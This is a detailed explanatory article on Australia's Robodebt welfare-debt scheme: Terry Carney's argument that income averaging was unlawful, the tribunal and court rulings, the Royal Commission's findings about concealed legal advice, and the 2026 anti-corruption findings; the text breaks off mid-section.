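# Terry Carney's early warnings about Robodebt and the findings of the Royal Commission

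## What Robodebt did and why Carney called it unlawful, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that raised debts against current and former welfare recipients by comparing the income they had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was initially called the Online Compliance Intervention. The Department of Human Services (DHS) operated it through its agency Centrelink, which pays most Australian benefits. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, encountered the scheme while hearing cases on the federal tribunal that reviews social security decisions, where he had sat part-time for nearly forty years. In 2017 he ruled that such debts had no legal basis, and from 2018 he made the same argument in print.

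### From data match to debt notice

Employers in Australia report what they pay each worker to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). Centrelink had compared those reports with recipients' own declarations since 2001, according to the lawyers in two later test cases, writing in Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020). Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, read them, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply pay details, according to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Carney's *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (2018) says that around seven per cent of some 300,000 mismatches a year were handled this way.

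In February 2015, DHS officials proposed to pursue the rest. The government adopted the idea in its May budget as the main part of a package it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The government first targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. Pilots ran in 2015. The online version started on a small scale in July 2016 and was fully released that September. Soon afterwards, DHS was sending 20,000 notices a week.

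The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), to which the Commonwealth agreed, describes the procedure as it stood from 2017. DHS took the person's total pay for a financial year from the ATO figures, multiplied it by the share of the year that the person had spent on benefit, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the two differed, DHS posted a letter with the employment dates and the earnings. If the person did not answer within 28 days, a compliance officer divided the total pay evenly over the fortnights of the employment period and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount in each fortnight, a method called income averaging. Any amount Centrelink had paid above the recalculated benefit became the debt.

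Answering the letter did not always help. According to the Commission's overview, some people went online and confirmed the yearly figure because it was correct as a yearly total. Nobody had warned them that Centrelink would then spread it across the year. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had put through the online system.

DHS designed that first online version to need as little human involvement as possible. The later version required the officer to search the person's file for an explanation and to phone them twice, but these steps may not have added much. The officer handling the case of Deanna Amato, a former student, ran a provisional calculation at about 8.21 on the morning of 27 February 2018 and rang her three minutes later. The officer rang again the next day and applied the averaged figures at 11.42 that morning,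 before anyone had obtained her payslips from her employer.

Centrelink then sent a debt notice, often with a 10 per cent penalty. It deducted the money from the person's current benefits. If the person no longer received benefits, Centrelink asked for a repayment plan, sent in debt collectors or had the ATO hand over the person's tax refund.

### What averaging does to a truthful declaration

Suppose someone earned $1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the 2016–17 financial year, $13,000 in all, and then lost the job. For the other 13 fortnights, this person received Newstart Allowance, the unemployment payment at the time, and truthfully declared no income. The employer reported the whole financial year to the tax office as the period of employment, which the rules allowed.

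The person was on benefit for half the year, so the data match sets half of $13,000 against a declared income of nil and shows a gap of $6,500. Averaging then assigns $500 to every fortnight. Newstart recipients could at that time earn $104 a fortnight without any loss of benefit. They lost 50 cents for each dollar between $104 and $254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. On an income of $500 the reduction is therefore:

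0.50 × ($254 − $104) + 0.60 × ($500 − $254) = $75.00 + $147.60 = $222.60

Over 13 fortnights on benefit this comes to $2,893.80, or about $3,183 with the penalty. The true debt is zero. (The sum leaves out working credits, which let people carry unused free income forward and offset later earnings.)

If the employer had given the correct end date, averaging would have covered only the 13 fortnights of work and no debt would have appeared. But employers did not have to be that exact, and exact dates protect only people whose pay is steady while they work. Many recipients had several casual jobs in a year. Similar errors occurred in real cases. Carney cites examples from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government agencies. One alleged debt of $5,874.53 fell to nothing once Centrelink had the actual earnings, and another fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

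### Carney's legal argument

Carney told the Royal Commission that he had been sceptical from the moment he read the budget papers (ABC News, 2023). He objected to the arithmetic because an average reveals nothing about the figures behind it unless they are all the same. He liked to compare the scheme to working out a fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual total by 26. He also objected on legal grounds, and that argument has four steps.

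Under the Social Security Act 1991, a debt exists only if a provision of the Act creates it. The relevant provision covers the difference between what Centrelink paid a person and what the person was entitled to. For Newstart and similar payments to people of working age, entitlement depends on gross income in each fortnight. Carney found nothing in the Act that allowed a notional average to replace the actual figure. Entitlement to age pensions depends on annual income, and DHS did not apply the scheme to them.

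On the question of who must prove a debt, Carney relied on *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security*, a 1984 decision of the Full Federal Court about a pension for incapacity. The judges held that neither side in a social security case bears an onus of proof as litigants do in court. The official has to be satisfied of the relevant facts, and if the evidence leaves the official unsure, the outcome depends on the type of decision. An official who cannot tell whether to cancel a pension must leave it in place. Carney applied the same reasoning to debts, arguing that an official who cannot tell what a person earned in a given fortnight has no debt to raise. He borrowed the term "practical onus" to describe Centrelink's position. He simplified this in shorter pieces. In a 2019 article for the lawyers' magazine LSJ, he described *McDonald* as placing the onus of proof on Centrelink, which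 goes further than the judgment but leads to the same result for an unproven debt.

The third step concerns the strength of proof required. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938) the High Court held that a serious allegation needs stronger evidence than a trivial one, even where the test remains the balance of probabilities. Justice Dixon warned against being satisfied by "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". An alleged debt to the state carries stigma and can affect a person's credit standing, and applicants for admission to a profession may have to disclose it. Carney thought it inconceivable that an averaged figure could meet the standard in *Briginshaw*.

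Finally, a recipient's failure to reply adds nothing to the evidence. The data-matching legislation let Centrelink act on a mismatch after giving 28 days' notice, but Carney read it as leaving the ordinary rules about debts intact, apart from a narrow exception for overpayments during the notice period. The official must still make findings even if the recipient accepts the averaged figure. One reason people had nothing to send was that Centrelink's website told them until late 2016 to keep payslips for six months, while the debts went back as far as 2010.

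Carney's argument was narrower than the word "illegal" may suggest. He accepted that a mismatch was a proper reason to investigate, that asking the recipient first was common sense, and that some people had been overpaid. He also accepted that averaging gives the right answer for someone with one job and constant pay, but such people were rare. His later lecture, *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026), cites departmental data showing that fewer than one in ten recipients had stable incomes.

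### The government's answer

Centrelink maintained that nothing about the scheme was "inconsistent with the legislation", and the government added that it had not changed "how income was assessed or how debts were calculated". A summary of Carney's case on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy includes both statements and his reply. Parliament had not amended the law, but Carney argued that the existing law called for actual fortnightly income amounts. The government also stressed that recipients could correct the record before any debt arose. *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reported evidence of a view within DHS that staff could rely on tax office data when they could not reach an employer.

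The government's main outside support was the Ombudsman's April 2017 report, which found that the scheme's business rules accurately captured legislative and policy requirements. Ministers cited it against critics for years. Carney admired much of the report but saw a glaring omission in its treatment of the law, because the Ombudsman had not made Centrelink produce its legal reasoning.

The government could have given a better defence of averaging by relying on *McDonald* itself, where Justice Woodward accepted that a decision-maker may draw an unfavourable inference if a person fails to produce evidence on facts that only that person knows. This defence would have had two difficulties. Centrelink could compel employers and banks to produce pay records, so a recipient's past wages were hardly a private fact. The decision-maker would also still have had to arrive at a sum, and a yearly total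 is compatible with almost any debt between zero and the averaged amount. In Carney's experience on the tribunal, Centrelink defended the debts without making this or any other argument about their legal foundation.

### The five decisions of 2017

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) could reconsider both the facts and the law in a government decision, and replace it. Welfare cases went first to a lower tier, which sat in private and did not publish its decisions. Carney gave his first ruling on Robodebt there on 8 March 2017, according to minister Bill Shorten's statement to parliament in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He ruled the same way in four more appeals that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

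Carney's main reason was that averaged tax data alone could not establish what a person had earned in a fortnight, and so could not establish an overpayment. Other tribunal members also set debts aside on that ground, but Carney's decisions examined the statute and case law in more detail to explain why the debts could not stand without further evidence. In early 2017 the tribunal had also directed Centrelink to explain in writing why it believed the scheme was lawful, but Centrelink did not provide an adequate legal basis.

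In his 2018 article, Carney considered four orders a tribunal could make after finding such a debt unproven. It could declare that there was no debt. It could adjourn and collect the pay records itself, which the lower tier had neither the time nor the staff to do, or adjourn and make Centrelink collect them. Carney preferred the fourth option, which was to cancel the decision and send it back with a direction that any new debt must be based on actual earnings in the relevant fortnights. He reasoned that a real overpayment might exist, though usually a smaller one, and that Centrelink could in any case raise a properly proven debt later.

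This order was cautious, and Carney's later writing shows its weakness. Centrelink could comply in one person's case and keep averaging income in everyone else's. DHS did this, and appealed none of his five decisions. His appointment ended later in 2017, which left him free to publish.

### Why the safeguards failed

*The New Digital Future for Welfare* appeared in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum* in March 2018. A Senate committee had recommended that the department resume full responsibility for verifying debts against actual fortnightly earnings, and Carney replied that the law already required this. The model litigant duty also requires the Commonwealth to act fairly in legal proceedings. Carney thought Centrelink had arguably breached this duty by defending averaged debts that it knew the tribunal was overturning, while never contesting the legal point.

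By April 2018, Carney was mainly puzzled by how an error he considered simple had lasted. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018), a blog post he published that month, compared Robodebt with *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case in which the High Court promptly struck down an unlawful policy of withholding benefits from school leavers. By the time of Robodebt, welfare recipients could also turn to the AAT, the Ombudsman and a simpler form of legal challenge in the Federal Court, but none of these had stopped the scheme in nearly two years.

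Carney explained his view more fully in a journal article that is easy to confuse with the post. *Robo-debt illegality* (2019), whose subtitle refers to "seven veils", identifies failures at seven levels. The government could rush an automated system into use because no binding standards prevented it. The Ombudsman and the Audit Office were not diligent enough, and Centrelink fell short of ethical administration and of the model litigant duty. The secrecy of the AAT's lower tier let an agency lose case after case without public notice. Legal aid bodies and community legal centres lacked secure, independent funding, and Centrelink could thwart a test case by settling it. Private lawyers working for free did not fill the gap. Carney saw behind these failures a political and media culture in which there was little concern when the government breached the rights of people on welfare.

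Carney's explanation is persuasive on the tribunal, where he had seen the practice himself, but more speculative elsewhere. He did not have the department's files, and in the blog post he wrote only of "what appears to be a deliberate policy" of not appealing. Victoria Legal Aid's lawyers cite a figure that strongly supports him. Only 1.1 per cent of the debts went through a statutory internal review, which had to come before the AAT, so even a tribunal that decided every case correctly would have reached very few of the people affected. Carney thought many of the others assumed Centrelink must be right and tried to pay quickly. According to figures he gave in LSJ, the scheme had raised 500,281 debts worth $1.25 billion by March 2019.

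### Amato and the class action

Victoria Legal Aid filed the first Federal Court challenge in February 2019 on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, from whom Centrelink had demanded $3,725.04. Within a week, Centrelink cut the debt to $602.87. It then recalculated without averaging, accepted the income she had originally declared, and found that she owed nothing. The Commonwealth argued that the court no longer had a dispute to decide. Victoria Legal Aid responded in June with a second case, on behalf of Deanna Amato.

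Amato worked for one employer throughout 2011–12, full-time until she began to study in February and casually after that. She received Austudy, a student payment, for six fortnights between April and June. Her pay for the year was $24,811, so averaging gave her roughly $950 a fortnight, almost four times what she had actually earned per fortnight while receiving Austudy. Centrelink wrote to an address she had left in 2014, and she learned of the debt when Centrelink took her tax refund of $1,709.87. After she sued, Centrelink obtained her payslips and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48. Documents her lawyers later obtained showed that it had underpaid her by just over $480.

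On 19 November 2019, two weeks before the hearing, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged tax data. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible, called the change one of a series of "refinements" and did not apologise, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian court case reveals flaws in ‘robo-debt’ benefits programme*. The following Monday, the government's lawyers conceded the central points in a letter to the court, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

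Justice Jennifer Davies made the orders by consent on 27 November. She declared that the demand for payment was not valid, because the information before the officer could not have satisfied anyone that Amato owed the debt. A note to the orders gives the reasons, in wording both sides had agreed. The calculation assumed that she had earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. Nothing supported that assumption, and her own declarations contradicted it. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. Without a valid debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were also invalid, and the Commonwealth paid her $92.06 in interest.

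In *Run-away Robodebt Train Derailed*, the slides for a talk in October 2020, Carney declared his analysis "vindicated by Amato". He was right on the main point, because the agreed reasons rest on the absence of evidence about actual fortnightly income, which is where his own argument started. The reasons do not appear to depend on *Briginshaw*. Because the Commonwealth conceded, no judge heard the two sides argue the question. The orders dealt with one woman's debt, and it took a further case to get money for everyone else.

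The law firm Gordon Legal had filed that case, the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, on the day the government abandoned averaging. In May 2020 the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel those still unpaid. It estimated the refunds at $721 million. According to the Royal Commission's overview, the government eventually returned $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. Carney reads the second figure as including the refunds. The parties settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was to begin.

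A further settlement in 2025 cost the government $548.5 million, and the Federal Court approved it in June 2026. In his lecture, Carney says the whole scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and he gives its cost to the government as $2.3 billion in one passage and $2.4 billion in another.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme was established on 18 August 2022, almost three years after the government conceded in court that a debt based on income averaging alone was unlawful. The commission could start from that concession and examine what officials and ministers had known while the scheme was running.

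## What the Royal Commission found about the legal advice and the tribunal decisions

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, was the sole commissioner of the Robodebt Royal Commission. She could compel documents and testimony, but she could not convict anyone or award compensation. By the commission's own count, she held 303 hours of hearings, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth. She delivered her report of more than 990 pages, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, on 7 July 2023.

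Direct evidence was scarce, so the Robodebt Royal Commission relied heavily on emails, briefs and other documents. Its account of who wrote what to whom is therefore solid, but many of its findings about motive are inferences, and some contradict the testimony of the people concerned. A chapter summary by the Attorney-General's Department, later released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, gives page references for most of the report's findings on the years up to 2017.

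### The 2014 advice

Robodebt began as an idea in DHS's compliance branch. In a June 2014 minute, officers there proposed to average tax data and wrote that legislation was no barrier, because section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act already let them average income. The Commission called this a complete misunderstanding. The section allows a form of averaging only in specified circumstances. Two officers who worked on the proposal, neither of them a lawyer, told the Commission that averaging still produced a fortnightly figure and that DHS had "always used" it to calculate debts. In DHS's own 2014 analysis, however, just over 95 per cent of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts it calculated manually (page 42).

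The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security law, and its officers reacted badly when DHS described the plan in October 2014. They asked their own lawyers, who advised late that year that a debt derived from "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislative framework (pages 40 to 41). The wording was mild, but senior DSS officials understood the objection. In January 2015 an official, Whitecross, strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, against the proposal. Wilson agreed in evidence that the legal advice he had described to her "was unequivocal". Finn Pratt, the head of the department, did not recall seeing Whitecross's email at the time, but called it "excellent advice" when he read it at the hearing.

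According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Commission found no evidence that DSS gave the 2014 advice to DHS at the time. DSS did send DHS a list of its objections in January 2015. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, passed the list to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He and the two officers who drafted a reply all accepted in evidence that the reply contained no sensible answer to the legal point (page 67).

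### What Cabinet read in 2015

DHS responded to the objection by rewording the proposal. Withnell's 23 January draft brief for Scott Morrison, the Social Services Minister, no longer contained the words "smoothing", "averaging" or "apportioning", or any mention of a change in the law (page 72). The version Morrison signed on 20 February referred to legislative change, but it was not immediately clear that averaging was the reason for it. The Commission nevertheless found that the brief had informed him of the connection.

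Five weeks later, on 25 March, the proposal went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee. It contained a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated" and no explicit reference to averaging. The Commission concluded that ministers who did not know the history were likely to be misled (page 89). In January 2017, when criticism of the scheme was at its height, Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, gave her staff much the same assurance, which the Commission found was false.

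Holmes found that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that his superior Malisa Golightly knew the proposal was misleading. Campbell accepted that it was apt to mislead but called her failure to correct it an "oversight". Holmes thought such an oversight would have been extraordinary for someone so senior and experienced, and concluded on page 98 that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. The promised savings depended on averaging, and Morrison wanted the proposal to go ahead.

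Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was a "foundational way" in which DHS worked. Holmes rejected that evidence as untrue and found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the need for new legislation had disappeared. She cleared Marise Payne, the Human Services Minister, because Payne had been entitled to rely on the written assurance. She accepted that Wilson had not known DHS would go ahead with averaging, but thought Wilson had avoided enquiring too closely.

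### What the Ombudsman received in 2017

When the Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017, DHS had no legal advice on averaging as Robodebt used it. Its acting secretary asked for advice on 6 January. The Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop work on the request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful (page 189).

DSS had legal advice dating from 2014, but when Wilson and two colleagues met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January, they disclosed neither that advice nor any doubt about the scheme's legality. All three knew by then that DHS was averaging income. Wilson and one of the colleagues, Emma Kate McGuirk, said they had not known this before January, but the Commission did not believe them. Both had attended a presentation in March 2016 where DHS showed slides disclosing the averaging.

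Two days after the meeting, McGuirk asked Anne Pulford, a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice, for a new opinion. Pulford now advised that DHS could lawfully act on averaged tax data as a last resort. Using averaging only as a last resort did not change what the figures could prove. The Commission found that the advice was wrong, that Pulford most likely knew it was wrong, and that pressure from McGuirk had influenced her.

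On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for the legal basis of averaging. A draft reply dated 23 February had both opinions attached, but DSS sent only the favourable one. Wilson could not recall who had made that decision. The Commission found that she had made it, and described her conduct on page 218 as an attempt to conceal critical information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) contains a similar conclusion.

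Government News' *DSS public servants involved in deception of ombudsman* reported that DSS never sent the Ombudsman the 2014 advice, but the Commission's chronology shows that DSS sent it a week later. DHS had separately supplied the brief Morrison signed, which referred to legislative change, and the Ombudsman's office wrote again to ask about it. On 1 March DSS sent a single document combining the two opinions. DSS said that DHS had taken its concerns into account and "made adjustments to the process". The Commission called this plainly false (page 219). The Ombudsman's staff therefore had the unfavourable advice, and a false reason to disregard it, before they finished their report.

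Annette Musolino, the chief counsel of DHS, also knew of two internal opinions that fell within the Ombudsman's request, and did nothing to have them produced. Pratt then signed a letter stating that the scheme complied with legislative requirements. The Commission found that he was unaware of the 2014 advice and had not asked whether his department held any. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and printed it with the April 2017 report. Both departments continued to quote it.

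The Ombudsman's office was itself partly at fault. Its staff still doubted what DSS had told them, and their draft report raised questions about legality that the published version omitted. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, told the Commission that he should have referred the department to the AAT, according to The New Daily's *Watchdog doubts legality robodebt scheme* (2023). The Commission found that he had failed to confront a fundamental issue and that his report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*.

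The Ombudsman's office had asked both departments for legal advice, and had asked DSS again, although Carney had criticised it for not making Centrelink produce its legal reasoning. The office's main failure was to publish its report without resolving its doubts about the departments' answers.

### The Clayton Utz draft of 2018

The Commission found that Carney's March 2018 article, together with another AAT decision against averaging, led DSS to seek further legal advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, The Canberra Times reported. In August the firm sent a draft advising that the law did not permit averaging as Robodebt used it. DSS did not have the advice finalised or act on it, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

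Several people at DSS knew what the draft contained. Allyson Essex, a branch manager, testified that she told her superior Nathan Williamson that August, "we've gotten advice that it's not legal", according to a news report reposted by the blog theworker1891 (2023). Campbell, who had moved from DHS in September 2017, was by then head of DSS. She said she did not learn of the draft until November 2019, and Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* confirms that nobody had given it to her.

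Holmes thought the draft should have led DSS to at least seek further advice immediately from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister. She added that if DSS had shown it to DHS in August 2018, DHS should have gone to the Solicitor-General sooner than it did. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Officials behind failed robodebt scheme escape investigation by corruption body*, DHS waited six weeks to tell DSS after learning from the Solicitor-General that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis.

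The Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018. The departments replied that averaged income was the best evidence available and that they used it only when the recipient had supplied nothing better (quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). DSS had paid for an opinion on this question by that year, but it is unclear whether the opinion had arrived when the departments replied.

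### The rulings that DHS did not appeal

Hearings in the AAT's lower tier were private, and usually only the recipient attended. The rulings were unpublished, and each bound DHS only in the case at hand. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech Justice Emilios Kyrou (2024) gave as the AAT's president, sets out what the Commission found about these cases.

Before his ruling of 8 March 2017, Carney invited the department to the hearing, but it did not attend. In its written submissions, the department did not answer two of his legal questions or consider whether averaging was lawful (page 558). Officials then concluded that they had no grounds to challenge his decision.

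Either side could have asked the AAT's upper tier to hear the case again. The department would then have had to appear and defend averaging in public, and the tribunal would usually have published its reasons. A further appeal to the Federal Court could have settled the law for every recipient.

DHS's lawyers reviewed the adverse decisions and found no error of law to challenge. This is a weak explanation for not challenging them, because the upper tier reconsidered cases afresh and DHS did not need to show an error. It also undercut DHS's position, since if the decisions were legally correct, DHS had no basis for making the same kind of calculation in other cases. A recommendation of May 2018, two months after Carney's article appeared, advised against a challenge for a different reason, which was that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole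 scheme.

DHS also justified its position by pointing out that some AAT members had accepted averaging. The Commission replied that those members, unlike Carney, had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles relevant to whether averaging was lawful.

The Commission identified a more specific failure to meet the model litigant duty than Carney had. It found that DHS should have told the AAT about his decision when later cases raised the same issue (page 559). The department's secretary was also required by statute to have regard to relevant AAT decisions, but could not do so because nobody passed on the adverse rulings. In the class action in 2021, the Federal Court judge had already written that the hardship could have been avoided if the Commonwealth had heeded the rulings or appealed them to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* reprints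 the passage.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch at DHS, told the Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said nobody could read 13,000 decisions a year. But her branch had already identified this one. By May 2017 it appeared in a document summarising the tribunal's Robodebt cases, which Bundy sent to Musolino. The Commission inferred that the ruling's importance was obvious to Bundy and said she should have read it and, if necessary, sought legal advice (page 240). She accepted that by not appealing, DHS had in effect admitted the decision was correct. The Commission attributed her inaction to a culture at DHS that discouraged this kind of reflection.

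DHS received a similar warning from outside the tribunal that July. Peter Hanks KC, a barrister, presented a paper criticising the scheme at an administrative law conference, and a DHS lawyer in the audience emailed Musolino a running summary. Campbell had a version by 8.41 that evening. Holmes was concerned by Campbell's apparent lack of interest in it. She also found that Musolino did not recommend outside advice because Musolino knew the executives did not want it.

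### How many rulings there were

The Commission counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the AAT was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because DHS had calculated all or part of it by averaging. In about 114 others, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. On those figures, the department lost roughly four in five of these cases.

Other sources give smaller numbers. During the hearings Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, told parliament that Carney had identified 210 cases. Carney himself referred to "220 rulings invalidating Robodebt" in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), several months after the Commission had published its higher figure of 431. Differences in what was counted may explain much of the gap. Only some of the 431 decisions held that averaged debts were unlawful, and the Commission's period extends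 more than two years beyond the end of the scheme. Carney made five decisions himself, and none of these totals is a count of those.

### Carney's evidence and the end of his appointment

Carney testified in Brisbane on 24 January 2023. The Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) took his statement, two of his journal articles and press coverage of his criticisms as exhibits. His most useful evidence was that, in his long experience, DHS "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major government policy, as The New Daily reported. Its failure to appeal any of the Robodebt rulings was therefore unusual.

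Carney's time on the tribunal had ended in September 2017, six months after his first Robodebt ruling, when an email told him that the government was not renewing his appointment. The Commission heard that several other people had also lost or changed jobs after raising concerns. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that these events "were part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny of the Scheme", but she did not find that they were unconnected. Carney told The Canberra Times that he was "actually pleased" to go. He said he would otherwise probably have stayed until March or April 2018, then resigned to speak publicly.

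### What the Commission confirmed and what it added

The Commission agreed with Carney on the central legal point. Like him, it accepted that averaging can be legitimate when other evidence, such as the recipient's own confirmation of a regular income, shows that the result is representative (page 17). It also confirmed his account of how private hearings and unpublished decisions had allowed DHS to lose cases repeatedly without changing the scheme.

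Carney had described a simple legal error that a series of weak safeguards failed to catch. The Royal Commission's main addition to this account was evidence of what officials knew. The documents show that DSS lawyers had identified the problem more than two years before Carney's first ruling, and that officials later concealed the lawyers' advice from one of the bodies meant to catch such errors.

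The evidence is weaker for Carney's suspicion that DHS had a deliberate policy of not appealing. The May 2018 recommendation shows that fear of publicity decided the advice in one case. DHS did not appeal any of the hundreds of other decisions either, so it is reasonable to infer the same motive, but the reason the lawyers recorded was that they had found no legal error.

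## The referrals and how they ended, 2023 to 2026

Holmes kept one chapter out of the report she delivered in July 2023. It named people whose conduct she thought other bodies should examine. In *Robodebt Royal Commission Confidential Chapter*, Mark Dreyfus (2024), then attorney-general, quoted her recommendation that it stay sealed so that publication would not "prejudice the conduct of any future civil action or criminal prosecution". Each referral passed on evidence, rather than a verdict, to a body whose powers might cover it, and that body had to decide what to do with it.

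Parts of the Royal Commission's report went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), the Australian Federal Police, the Australian Public Service Commission and the president of the ACT Law Society, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* also lists the heads of various Commonwealth agencies as recipients.

In September 2024, the Public Service Commission announced that it had found 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct 97 times between them. By November, Dreyfus considered the civil and criminal matters largely complete. He had planned to table the chapter that week but postponed it because the NACC had just agreed to reconsider six cases it had earlier declined to investigate. In March 2026 his successor, Michelle Rowland, told parliament that all investigations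 arising from the Royal Commission were over, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported.

### From refusal to investigation

The six people referred to the NACC were Morrison, Campbell, Withnell, Wilson, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, a group manager at DSS. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of its eventual investigation, dates the earlier decision not to investigate to 16 April 2024, although an appendix implies that it came before 12 February. A deputy commissioner made the decision on behalf of the commissioner, who had declared a conflict of interest over one of the six.

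After complaints from the public, the Inspector who oversees the NACC examined how it had reached the decision. The concern was apprehended bias, meaning that a fair-minded observer might doubt a decision-maker's impartiality, even if there is no actual bias. The Inspector found that the commissioner had made a mistake of law or fact in managing his conflict. The NACC's Act classes such a mistake as "officer misconduct". On 30 October 2024 the Inspector recommended that someone else reconsider the referrals.

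The commissioner appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, that December. In February 2025 Nettle decided that all six referrals alleged conduct that could amount to serious corruption. He thought an investigation would serve the public interest even if it only established that the evidence was insufficient. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner who had joined the NACC after the refusal, took charge of the investigation on 4 April. Nettle stayed on as her chief adviser and helped draft the findings.

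Between August and October, Kilgour's team examined 39 people, including the six, in private over 35 days and interviewed three more. The documents it obtained from the two departments largely duplicated material the Royal Commission already had. The new evidence was therefore mainly testimony, given roughly seven to ten years after the events. Kilgour noted that the Royal Commission's proceedings had plainly coloured what many witnesses said.

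### The findings of March 2026

The NACC published its report on 11 March 2026, and the government released the sealed chapter the next day.

Kilgour relied on two parts of the statutory definition of corrupt conduct: conduct that harms, or could harm, the honest or impartial exercise of an official's powers, and breach of public trust. The NACC had never made a finding against an official under either part, so she had to decide how broadly the first applied. Wilson's lawyers argued that misleading the Ombudsman was not corrupt because it could not have made the Ombudsman act dishonestly. Kilgour replied that officials who perform their own duties dishonestly are corrupt, whether or not they affect anyone else's honesty. Incompetence is not corrupt conduct, even when it causes great damage.

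She applied the balance of probabilities, with the caution required by *Briginshaw*, the case Carney had used against averaged debts.

| Person | Allegation in the sealed chapter | NACC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell (DHS) | Knew that the Cabinet proposal concealed averaging, and helped to word it | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading DSS |
| Serena Wilson (DSS) | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, for two written replies |
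| Catherine Halbert (DSS) | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino (DHS) | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell (DHS) | Took part in misleading Cabinet, halted legal advice and stopped a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison (minister) | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

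The finding against Withnell concerns a meeting on 27 February 2015. DSS had objected that averaging needed new legislation, and Withnell told two of its managers, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had the document reworded to match. Kilgour found the changes cosmetic, because the plan could not work without averaging. DHS could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, but the proposal was for about 867,000 over three years. She thought the demands of Withnell's superior, Malisa Golightly, had worn him down, and that he had given up "insisting on integrity in favour of a quieter life".

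Holmes had concluded that Withnell also set out to mislead Cabinet. Kilgour was not satisfied that he had. Two of Withnell's subordinates sincerely believed that existing law allowed the plan, and she thought they might have persuaded him. To reach that view, she had to doubt his evidence that he had always considered automatic averaging unlawful without new legislation. Her reasoning also answers only part of Holmes's charge, because a sincere mistake about the law could explain why the proposal mentioned no legal obstacle but not why it left out averaging.

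Wilson's case centred on the two replies DSS sent the Ombudsman in early 2017. No document shows who removed the unfavourable 2014 advice from the first reply, and no witness could remember, but Wilson conceded in the private hearings that she probably had. She also approved the second reply, which falsely stated that DHS had adjusted the scheme. Her lawyers argued that she had too little time to reflect on the draft. Kilgour pointed out that she had it for almost three hours and could have taken longer.

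Kilgour rejected two of Holmes's other conclusions about Wilson. One was that Wilson had misled the Ombudsman's staff by staying silent about the advice at their first meeting, in January 2017. Kilgour regarded the meeting as preliminary and thought the staff already knew how the scheme worked from press coverage and "Professor Carney's article". The reference to the article is puzzling, because Carney's first ruling came two months after the meeting and his first article on the scheme came a year after that.

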